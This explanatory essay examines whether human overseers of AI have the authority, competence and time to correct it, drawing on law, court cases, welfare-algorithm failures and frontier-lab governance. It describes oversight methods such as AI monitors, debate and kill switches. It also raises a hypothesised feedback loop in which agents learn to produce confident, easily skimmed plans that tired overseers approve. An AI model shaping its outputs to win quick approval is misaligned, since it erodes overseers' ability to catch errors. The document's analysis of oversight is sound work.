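# Authority, Competence and Time in the Oversight of Advanced AI

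## What do authority, competence and time mean in oversight?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does, judge whether it is right, and step in when it is wrong. Hospitals, banks and welfare agencies rely on it as a safeguard for automated decisions. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and companies that build advanced AI use human judgement to train their models and to check them afterwards. The person or body responsible for the checking is the overseer. To correct a system, an overseer needs authority (the power to overrule it), competence (the ability to tell when it is wrong) and time (enough to spot the error and overrule the system before the harm sets in). An overseer can have any two of these without the third, and the paperwork may not show what is missing.

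### A pharmacist and a dosing rule

Infusion pumps drip drugs into a patient's vein. They carry a drug library, a table of dose limits that triggers a warning when a nurse programs too high a dose. Keeping the table current is tedious. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a panel of hospital pharmacists and informatics specialists. The panel suggested that AI could follow the medical literature and recommend updates, which clinicians would approve or reject. The panel knew of no AI already used in such pumps, so the case that follows is invented, though it stays close to the panel's suggestion.

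An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little human direction) reads a new guideline and proposes a higher limit for an opioid painkiller on every ward of a hospital. The guideline covers only patients on ventilators, which make up for the way opioids slow breathing. Patients on ordinary wards have no ventilator, so the proposal is dangerous. A pharmacist must approve it before it takes effect. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) calls this kind of arrangement "human-confirmed execution" and requires the human's authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

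Suppose she spots the mistake in a few minutes and has the whole afternoon to deal with it, but her screen has only two buttons, "approve" and "approve with comment". Although she writes a long comment, the new limit still goes live at midnight and is logged as "approved by a human".

In another case, she has a reject button that works and the same free afternoon. This time the screen shows the drug, the old limit, the new limit and a fluent summary of the guideline that leaves out the word "ventilated". She has seen the new figure in intensive care. She thinks about it for an hour and approves the change, which is logged as "approved by a human".

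The reviewer may also have the button, the full guideline and twenty years of experience with opioids, but too little time. Suppose the proposal is one of 300 that the agent produced overnight, and the hospital has set aside fifty minutes for the queue, or ten seconds for each proposal. *Pharmacist Remote Review of Medication Prescriptions for Appropriateness* found that a pharmacist needed 8.9 minutes on average to review one child's record in intensive care, and that each additional drug added 0.8 minutes. At 8.9 minutes per proposal, the queue would take more than 44 hours. A dosing rule may well be quicker to check than a patient's record, but it would have to be about fifty times quicker to fit the time available. She approves the proposals without time to check them properly, and the log records each one as "approved by a human".

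The log would look the same for each of these afternoons as for a day when the proposal was sound and the pharmacist had everything she needed. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) states that a person who merely rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe systems that include a human to tick a box but aren't designed to respect that human's judgement.

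Writers on oversight often use "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes them in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Meaningful oversight is active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. Effective oversight tangibly improves outcomes by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions more reliable and accountable. Oversight can be meaningful without being effective. For example, a pharmacist who corrects the opioid limit on a pump has improved a decision, but patients may be no safer if nurses habitually dismiss the pump's warnings. Both definitions describe results, so applying them requires finding out what the human changed, whereas authority, competence and time must be in place beforehand.

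### The three conditions

There is no agreed list of what an overseer needs, and the proposed requirements are scattered across law and research. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, complain that notions of human oversight "lack a common foundational understanding". As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes it, the AI Act calls for competent and trained staff with sufficient authority. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask that reviewers have evidence they can use, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in, and some way to alter what happens next. Grouping these requirements under authority, competence and time is convenient, but it is not a settled standard.

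*Authority* is the power to overrule, stop or change the system. To have it, an overseer needs a recognised right to refuse, a working means of refusing, and freedom from penalty for doing so. The pharmacist with two buttons may have had the right on paper, but she had no means of using it. Penalties are harder to see from outside. The EDPS observes that operators may hold back from an override for fear of the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been correct. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overriding the system should not harm an overseer's career under a throughput metric, which is a target for the number of cases a person gets through. Without authority, people have what Gaube and colleagues call "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

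*Competence* is the ability to tell whether the system is right or wrong in the case at hand, given the information available. A reviewer is competent if, given a mixture of sound and faulty proposals presented the way she normally sees them, she would reject the faulty ones and pass the sound ones. She has to do both, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error without using any judgement.

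Competence draws on both knowledge of the subject and the ability to spot this particular system's errors, but one person need not have both. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. The pharmacist knows opioids but may not know that this agent tends to lose track of which patients a guideline covers, while an engineer who has seen it make that mistake fifty times may know nothing about opioids. The EDPS recommends training operators on real examples of the system's failures because this can reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself.

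Competence in the sense meant here also depends on "the information available", so an excellent pharmacist with a misleading summary lacks it, and another pharmacology course would not help her. Manheim and Homewood, who treat the ability to detect failures as the basic requirement of all oversight, distinguish between reviewers who miss errors because they are fallible and reviewers who lack the understanding to find that type of error. Further review helps with the first problem but not the second, so five pharmacists who read the same truncated summary will probably all approve it.

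*Time* is enough attention to reach a judgement before the system's output takes irreversible effect. It depends on how much attention the overseer can give each case and on the reaction window, the interval between the first sign of a problem and the moment when correction is no longer possible. A reviewer with 300 proposals due at the end of the month has a long window but may still have very little attention for each. A nurse at the bedside of one patient can give that patient her full attention and yet can have only minutes to react. Manheim and Homewood describe the failure as a mismatch of speeds, in which harm arrives sooner than a human can understand and react. The window depends on what counts as irreversible. The hospital can change a wrong limit back the next morning, but it cannot take back a dose that a patient has already received.

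Real failures are harder to sort into authority, competence and time than the pharmacist's three afternoons. KevinMD's *the downsides of automating health care* (2015) retells the case of a boy in a San Francisco hospital who received 38½ pills of an antibiotic instead of one, despite an electronic record system and several safeguards. No AI agent was involved. The investigation found problems of competence, including an overly complex ordering program and a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor. The pharmacy was also too busy and staff were worn down by alerts, which are mostly problems of time. Finally, the hospital's culture may have discouraged people from questioning either authority or the computer.

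### Oversight in training and oversight in use

The pharmacist oversees a system in use, and her verdict determines whether a limit goes live. At a larger scale, an overseer's verdict may determine whether a company releases a new model. People also pass verdicts while a model is still learning. Developers ask them to compare or score its outputs, then adjust the model towards what those people preferred. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgements enter at every stage of this process, from curating the data to auditing the finished system and watching it work.

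A verdict in training changes the model, and so changes what it later does in places the overseer will never see. A person who scores outputs for a developer seldom needs courage to give a low score, since the score just enters a calculation, and usually no patient is waiting while she thinks. Good oversight therefore depends much more on her competence. If the pharmacist wrongly approves the opioid limit, one hospital has a bad rule, but a rater who rewards the same proposal during training may teach the agent that it can ignore the scope of a guideline, and it may then repeat the mistake wherever it is installed.

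*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for plans to have AI agents do AI safety research. Much of that research consists of tasks that have no clear-cut answer and are hard for people to supervise. Training directly on human feedback is not enough for these tasks, because "human approval does not indicate correctness".

The two kinds of oversight also affect each other. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves an agent's plans quickly, and the developer counts the approvals as successes and trains on them. The next version gets better at producing confident plans that are easy to skim, which overseers approve even faster. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever the measured target, approval, diverges from the real one, a correct action that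 somebody has examined properly. The loop is an argument about incentives, not a measured effect, but it is a reason to worry about the ten-second approval even when the proposal is harmless.

### Why advanced AI strains all three

The faster an AI agent acts, the less time people have to react. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that familiar tools such as emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not always work on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale, some of which have subagents of their own. The problem is worst when an agent's actions are consequential and irreversible.

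Time also affects competence over longer periods. Sienicki and Sienicki compare the interval between important changes to a deployed system with the time people need to assess a change and respond to it. If changes come faster than people can assess them, the pharmacist's knowledge of the agent's typical mistakes may be out of date. They add that this lag does not prove that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the change and a hospital can postpone an update.

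Mitchell and colleagues describe users who must approve so many requests that "approval fatigue" sets in and they stop looking closely, while the agent's plans, reasoning and tool calls accumulate faster than anyone can review them. They argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who mostly supervise automation lose the skills that supervision requires. The evidence for this in AI agents is still early. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, sometimes in the middle of a running plan. That seems right, but it shows only that adapting to agents is harder.

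Overseers may also have to judge answers they could not have produced. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that people may be unable to reliably evaluate the actions of a system far more capable than themselves. The usual reason for hope is that evaluating an answer is easier than generating it. A pharmacist who could never read a thousand papers overnight can still check whether one cited guideline covers patients without ventilators. This works when the answer comes with something the overseer can check, but much less well when the output is itself a broad judgement, such as whether a set of safety tests is good enough. How much such checking helps therefore depends heavily on how much of the important work consists of broad judgements.

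Authority weakens less obviously. Organisations deploy agents so that people need not be involved at every step, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine that value. Each refusal then reduces the benefit the organisation gets from the agent. A pharmacist who rejects forty proposals a day slows the work, and her manager can see the delay on a chart.

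### Supplying a condition and assuming it

Researchers and companies have proposed various ways to help the overseer. Some are scalable oversight methods, which are meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Recursive reward modelling uses AI systems trained on human judgements to help people evaluate the next, more capable system. An AI monitor checks another system's actions, reasoning or internal activity and flags or blocks what looks wrong. An audit is a structured examination of a model, or of the organisation that runs it, by people who did not build it or are not involved in its daily operation.

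A scheme *supplies* a condition if it gives the overseer more of it, and *assumes* a condition if it works only where the overseer already has it. Suppose the hospital adds a second AI that reads each cited guideline and attaches a note to the proposal, such as "covers ventilated patients only". For the pharmacist with the misleading summary, the note supplies the competence she lacked, and she rejects the change. The note does not help the pharmacist without a reject button, because it assumes authority she does not have. In the ten-second queue, the result depends on how many proposals carry notes. If five out of 300 do, the pharmacist can spend her fifty minutes on those five. If 280 do, her queue is hardly shorter and she has more to read.

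## What does the law ask of a human overseer?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It covers decisions about a person that have a legal effect, such as the loss of a benefit, or a similarly serious effect, such as the automatic rejection of a job application. Organisations may fully automate these decisions in only a few situations, for example when the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually ask for a human to look at the case.

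The article does not mention a reviewer's authority, competence or time. Much therefore depends on whether a decision is still "solely" automated when a clerk clicks "confirm" at the end of the process. European data protection regulators answered that question in draft guidelines in 2017. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary of the draft, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, oversight has to be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision". The reviewer should also make a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything the affected person has added.

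The regulators explicitly asked for authority and competence. The need for time follows only from the word "thorough", since nobody can assess a whole file thoroughly in ten seconds. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) covers the later view of the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), on one part of authority, which is that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding the system.

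Article 22 also gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do, because it does not cover decisions with real human involvement. EPIC, an American privacy campaign group, fears that the ICO's approach leaves "a massive loophole" for a human who presses a button while the software makes every meaningful choice. Regulators do not count pressing the button as human involvement, which closes the loophole on paper, but someone still has to find out what the reviewer actually did.

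### The UK reform and the "red" candidates

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Parliament rewrote its rules on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

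Article 22A of *CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The statute does not define "meaningful" and only requires people applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using someone's data to evaluate or predict things about them. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person, let them put their side, give them access to a human who can intervene, and let them contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

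The ICO's report on automated recruitment, published on 31 March 2026, made it clearer what "meaningful" might require. The report drew on voluntary talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Most of the employers believed their software only supported managers' decisions, but the ICO concluded in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that they were in practice using it to make the decisions.

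In one case in the chapter, a tool marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. The manager concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked on each one. A green candidate in the same round, whose answers the manager weighed, received a human decision.

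This manager seems to have had the power to advance a red candidate, along with the answers and at least some training, but did not give the reds attention. The ICO's test is whether a human has "the authority, discretion and competence" to alter the decision before it applies, or is passing on the system's result without meaningful consideration. The test does not list time, but the ICO raises it when explaining what went wrong. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying on the scores when applications came in large numbers.

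The case has too little detail to prove that the manager was short of time. It does not give the number of applications, and a manager with a free week might have skimmed the applications labelled red anyway, because a red label encourages skimming. The problem would then be automation bias, which extra time might not fix.

Employers' accounts of their checking do little to distinguish the two. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The manager's employer could truthfully have said that it checks outputs, and might also have believed that its checking was significant.

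### Is the UK guidance final?

The ICO put out new draft guidance on the same day as the recruitment report. Its chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) sets out five criteria for meaningful involvement. The human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
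- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take the relevant data and factors into account.

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision, while the human can still change it. This rule protects the reaction window but does not ensure that the reviewer gives each case enough attention. A manager who spends ten seconds on each of 300 candidates before the rejection emails go out meets the timing requirement. Requiring a review of every decision may even make such brief reviews more likely, since it adds cases without requiring more staff.

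The other kind of human review, which a person can request after an automated decision, has a deadline. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the draft, the ICO tells organisations to act within one month, or up to three if the request is complex. This limits how long the applicant waits but sets no minimum time for the review itself, so a request could sit in a queue for 29 days and then get a one-minute review. The draft does rule out "tokenistic" reviews, so a regulator could object to such a short one, but would have to base the objection on the quality of the review.

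The March text does not appear to have become final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO had indicated that it would finish the guidance over the summer. Arnold & Porter's legal advisory *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) still treated the text as a draft on 17 August. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced that a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. The Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among the next steps. This suggests that the guidance was still unfinished, but the phrase could refer to other products.

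A separate code of practice will carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, but Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect until 2027. Until then, the five criteria are no more than a good indication of how the regulator thinks.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Courts have also had to decide whether a human had really reviewed a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a claim by drivers who wanted the data behind Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Part of the dispute was whether those decisions were solely automated. Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it.

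The court found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, notes that the appeal court overturned the lower court on this point. The appeal court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

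It is hard to say which condition the Kraków team was missing. They may have had no real power to clear a driver, no way to judge the fraud signal, or too many cases. They may also have done careful work that Uber failed to document. The court did not need to settle this, because Uber claimed that the review was meaningful and could not support that claim.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 in August 2026. The French regulator CNIL cooperated on the case after receiving a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL gives the reason for the fine as the "complete absence of human intervention". The finding covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

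Uber disputes this and told Reuters that it would appeal. It said that its policies include human reviews and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The events date from 2018 to 2022.

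The fine doesn't prove that weak human review is expensive, because if the Dutch authority is right about the facts, these decisions had no reviewer whose authority, competence or time could be assessed. The 2023 ruling is more useful for judging a review that did take place, although it sets a very low bar by requiring only that a company be able to show that its reviewers did something.

### What the AI Act requires

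Involving a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and the courts. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn its output.

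Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 14(4) lists five things those people must be able to do. Three require competence: understanding what the system can and cannot do, staying alert to automation bias, and interpreting the output correctly. The other two require authority: disregarding or overriding the output, and stopping the system.

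Time is not one of the five, although most of them take time. An overseer who understands automation bias may be much less alert to it after 200 cases. The list omits time because a designer can build an override button but usually can't decide how many people a customer will employ to use it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, makes that choice.

Article 26(2), which the Commission reproduces in *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" could well include enough time, and a regulator might argue that a reviewer with ten seconds per case doesn't have the necessary support.

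The deployer could respond, however, that the size of its review team is its own decision. The third paragraph preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures that the system's provider has indicated.

But that paragraph also points to another way the Act could regulate review time, through the provider's instructions for use, which deployers must follow. If those instructions allowed no more than forty cases an hour per reviewer, a customer that ignored the limit would arguably be breaking the Act. This is an inference from how the paragraphs fit together, and providers have little reason to set such a limit, because it makes their product look expensive.

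These obligations do not apply yet. The EU postponed those for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation to 2 August 2028. Many AI agents may remain outside the rules even then. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and argues that the Act's oversight provisions do not suit systems meant to run largely without people well.

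### The Platform Work Directive

Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, goes further. It covers companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery firms. Article 10 requires the people who oversee a platform's automated systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority, explicitly including the authority to override automated decisions.

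The EU's Platform Work Directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. An overseer who reinstates a suspended driver against the software's advice, and turns out to be wrong, has legal protection if a manager tries to punish them for it. The AI Act's articles on oversight contain no similar protection.

The article also requires platforms to have sufficient human resources for effective oversight. This is the best counterexample to the claim that the law does not address time. The time available for each case is roughly staff hours divided by the number of cases, so a duty to have enough staff is close to a duty to provide enough time.

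This is still not quite the same, because the staffing duty concerns overseeing and evaluating the impact of individual decisions, and the directive requires a formal evaluation at least every two years. A platform could assign capable people to the evaluation and still rush those who handle each driver's case. A human must also make the most serious decisions, those to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, but the directive gives no figure for this. Because it is a directive, it takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass.

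### Is time really missing?

Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the UK's Article 22A mentions a reviewer's authority or competence. Those words come from regulators' guidance, and binding texts did not use them until the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive. The claim that binding law names authority and competence but leaves the reader to infer the need for time therefore needs correcting in its first half.

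| Text | Authority | Competence | Nearest thing to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | No | No | None |
| European guidelines on Article 22 (not binding) | Yes | Yes | "Thorough assessment" |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | No | No | Ministers may set rules on "how and when" safeguards operate |
| ICO draft guidance (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Review before the decision applies |
| AI Act Article 14(4) | Yes | Yes | None |
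| AI Act Article 26(2) | Yes | Yes | "Necessary support" |
| Platform Work Directive Article 10 | Yes, with protection from dismissal | Yes | Sufficient human resources |

The second half of the claim is better supported, because none of the texts in the table gives a reviewer a stated amount of time for a case. These laws contain plenty of deadlines, but the deadlines limit how late someone may act, which doesn't help the reviewer. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, for instance, police who use facial recognition to look for a particular suspect in recorded footage must generally request authorisation within 48 hours. The ICO's one month is the same kind of limit.

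This matters most to a reviewer who has to complain. Once Article 14 applies, a pharmacist with no reject button could point to the word "override", but one who has fifty minutes to review 300 proposals would have to persuade someone that "support" includes enough time, probably after something had already gone wrong.

### Would a minimum review time be arbitrary?

Lawmakers can reasonably reply that any fixed minimum time would be arbitrary. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, an HR manager reviews clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness. That review might take five minutes. Deciding whether a driver committed fraud could require a phone call, a look at several trips and a day's wait for documents. A single minimum would waste time in the first case and be far too short in the second. People can also wait out a minimum without thinking, and even thinking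 may not be enough. The pharmacist with the misleading summary spent an hour on the opioid limit and approved it.

This argument is convincing against requiring the same number of minutes for every decision, but less convincing against having any rule about time. Lawmakers choose somewhat arbitrary numbers when they want a rule that people can check. Article 26, for example, requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Article 14 also sets a fixed minimum of human effort by requiring, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it.

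A rule could also leave the number to the organisation, which might have to estimate how long a proper review takes, staff the work to match, and record what happened. Regulators would find this easier to inspect than most of what they now ask for. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that they can see procedure, such as whether a firm assigned and trained someone, but cannot easily verify whether that person is able to oversee the system. They can, however, count cases and staff hours. An absurd ratio of cases to hours would be strong evidence that the reviews were poor, though a sensible ratio would not prove that they were good.

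The UK could do this without a new Act. Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or do not count as meaningful human involvement, and they could presumably exclude reviews carried out under an impossible caseload. But the 2025 reform made the reviewer optional for most decisions. The ICO tells employers that they may either keep a human meaningfully involved or automate fully and offer the safeguards. The more a proper review costs, the more employers will choose to automate fully, and a human will then review a candidate's rejection only if the candidate asks.

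## When is the power to overrule an AI system real?

Many reviewers have the formal power to overrule a system but can't use it, because they lack the means or would suffer consequences if they did. Others lack even the formal power. The best-documented failures occurred in public agencies and mostly involved algorithms far simpler than today's AI.

### Advisers who could only advise

When the pandemic closed England's exam halls in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the EDPS, and disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately.

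Ofqual had competent people available to it, but they had no right to overrule anyone. The External Advisory Group it had set up had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the system, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

Advisers with a veto might not have used it. Teachers' predictions tend to be generous, and a sensible statistician might have preferred a flawed correction to none. Ofqual and ministers did have the power to overrule the algorithm. Within days of the A-level results, after loud protests, they dropped the calculated grades and let the teachers' grades stand, but by then students had already lost university places.

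### One override in 170

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles according to their "employment potential". It scored the answers to 24 questions, eight of which it filled in from existing records. About a third of people were assigned to the lowest profile, which excluded them from the regular support programmes, and they had no right of appeal.

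The counsellors who ran the interviews could change the result. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures from 2015 in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, showing that 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. Yet counsellors had changed only 0.58% of all profiles.

Half the staff had found the option and used it, so a hidden or broken button is an unlikely explanation. But counsellors had to type a justification to change the computer's profile, while accepting it required none. They also saw a green on-screen warning that the system registered every change. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

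The ministry could not simply give these offices orders. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that the ministry influenced them indirectly, through legislation and the computer systems it developed for them. The log of overrides let the ministry see what counsellors were doing. Logs are normally useful for oversight, but if staff must give a written reason only when they overrule the computer, overruling it becomes the risky choice. An organisation could reduce this problem by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agreed with the computer.

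A low override rate may also mean that the software is usually right, but that probably doesn't fully explain the low rate here. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. They attribute this reluctance partly to policy and to how the offices worked. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same tool, adds professional and technological factors.

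Polish counsellors were also short of time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about twenty seconds per question. Even a counsellor with full permission to override would have had little time to find out when to do it, so Poland is not a case of missing authority alone.

Counsellors also had quieter ways to influence the outcome. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors picked the closest option, such as "too much competition". Some made sure that a person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the automatic score. None of this counted as an override, so the figure of 0.58% measures only open disagreement and understates how much power the staff had. But this hidden influence was a poor substitute for real authority,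 because a counsellor could use it to harm a client as easily as to help one, and the ministry could not learn from it that its form needed another option.

In the end, people outside the job centres stopped the tool. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on procedural grounds that the profiling violated data protection standards, and a later government withdrew it.

### Robodebt and the cost of checking

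Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Many false debts arose because the scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. A woman who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to have hidden earnings while she was claiming.

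A clerk who looked at her payslips could have spotted this. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system, but many processed notices without proper review because internal policies and performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. A clerk who stopped to check would fall behind, so the targets discouraged overrides without managers having to forbid them.

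The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, because the staff's motives did not fit the job of protecting claimants. It can equally count as a failure of authority, since missing a target penalizes staff for using their power to refuse. The label affects the remedy. Someone who sees bad intentions might prescribe ethics training rather than change the targets that penalize refusal. Changing the targets seems the better place to start, since they helped produce the motives.

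Even with generous targets, a clerk could have corrected only one notice at a time. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that averaged income alone did not prove a debt. Correcting that mistake required the power to change the method, which only officials well above a clerk's level had.

### Does freedom to override help?

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) in which the reviewers had no manager and no caseload. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional looked at twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in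 which they decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had done well.

Some participants decided alone. Others saw recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

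Participants were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, but those with the generic AI discriminated against both women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

Participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, and the discrimination persisted. A high override rate is therefore no better proof of good oversight than Poland's low one.

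Both the EDPS and the EU Policy Lab (2025), a policy team within the Commission, also repeat the study's finding that professionals put their company's interests above fairness. That finding comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, not from the experiment itself, where nobody had an employer to please. The volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. This is plausible and fits what happened in Robodebt, but 13 volunteers can't show how common the attitude is. The volunteers also asked for better guidance on when to override, which an employer could provide fairly cheaply.

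### Who can stop a frontier model?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. A decision to train or release one is much bigger than a decision about a debt notice, but it can go wrong in similar ways, because the people who see a problem may not be able to act on it.

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described debates about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable. Researchers and employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous and there was no staff survey, so we can't tell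 from the story what share of employees agree.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The spokesperson also cited a recent model whose initial training Anthropic had delayed to do more security work.

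Within the companies, people near the top hold the formal power to stop a model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy (the Preparedness Framework), an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds.

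Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. A board chosen this way can replace a chief executive who ignores safety, but that is a slow remedy when a decision about releasing a model is due within days.

Using such powers can be harder than having them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days agreed to reinstate him, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Although that dispute was not about whether to stop a particular model, any board that wants to halt a valuable release has to expect pressure from investors and employees, and a committee that has never used its veto can't know how well it would hold up under that pressure.

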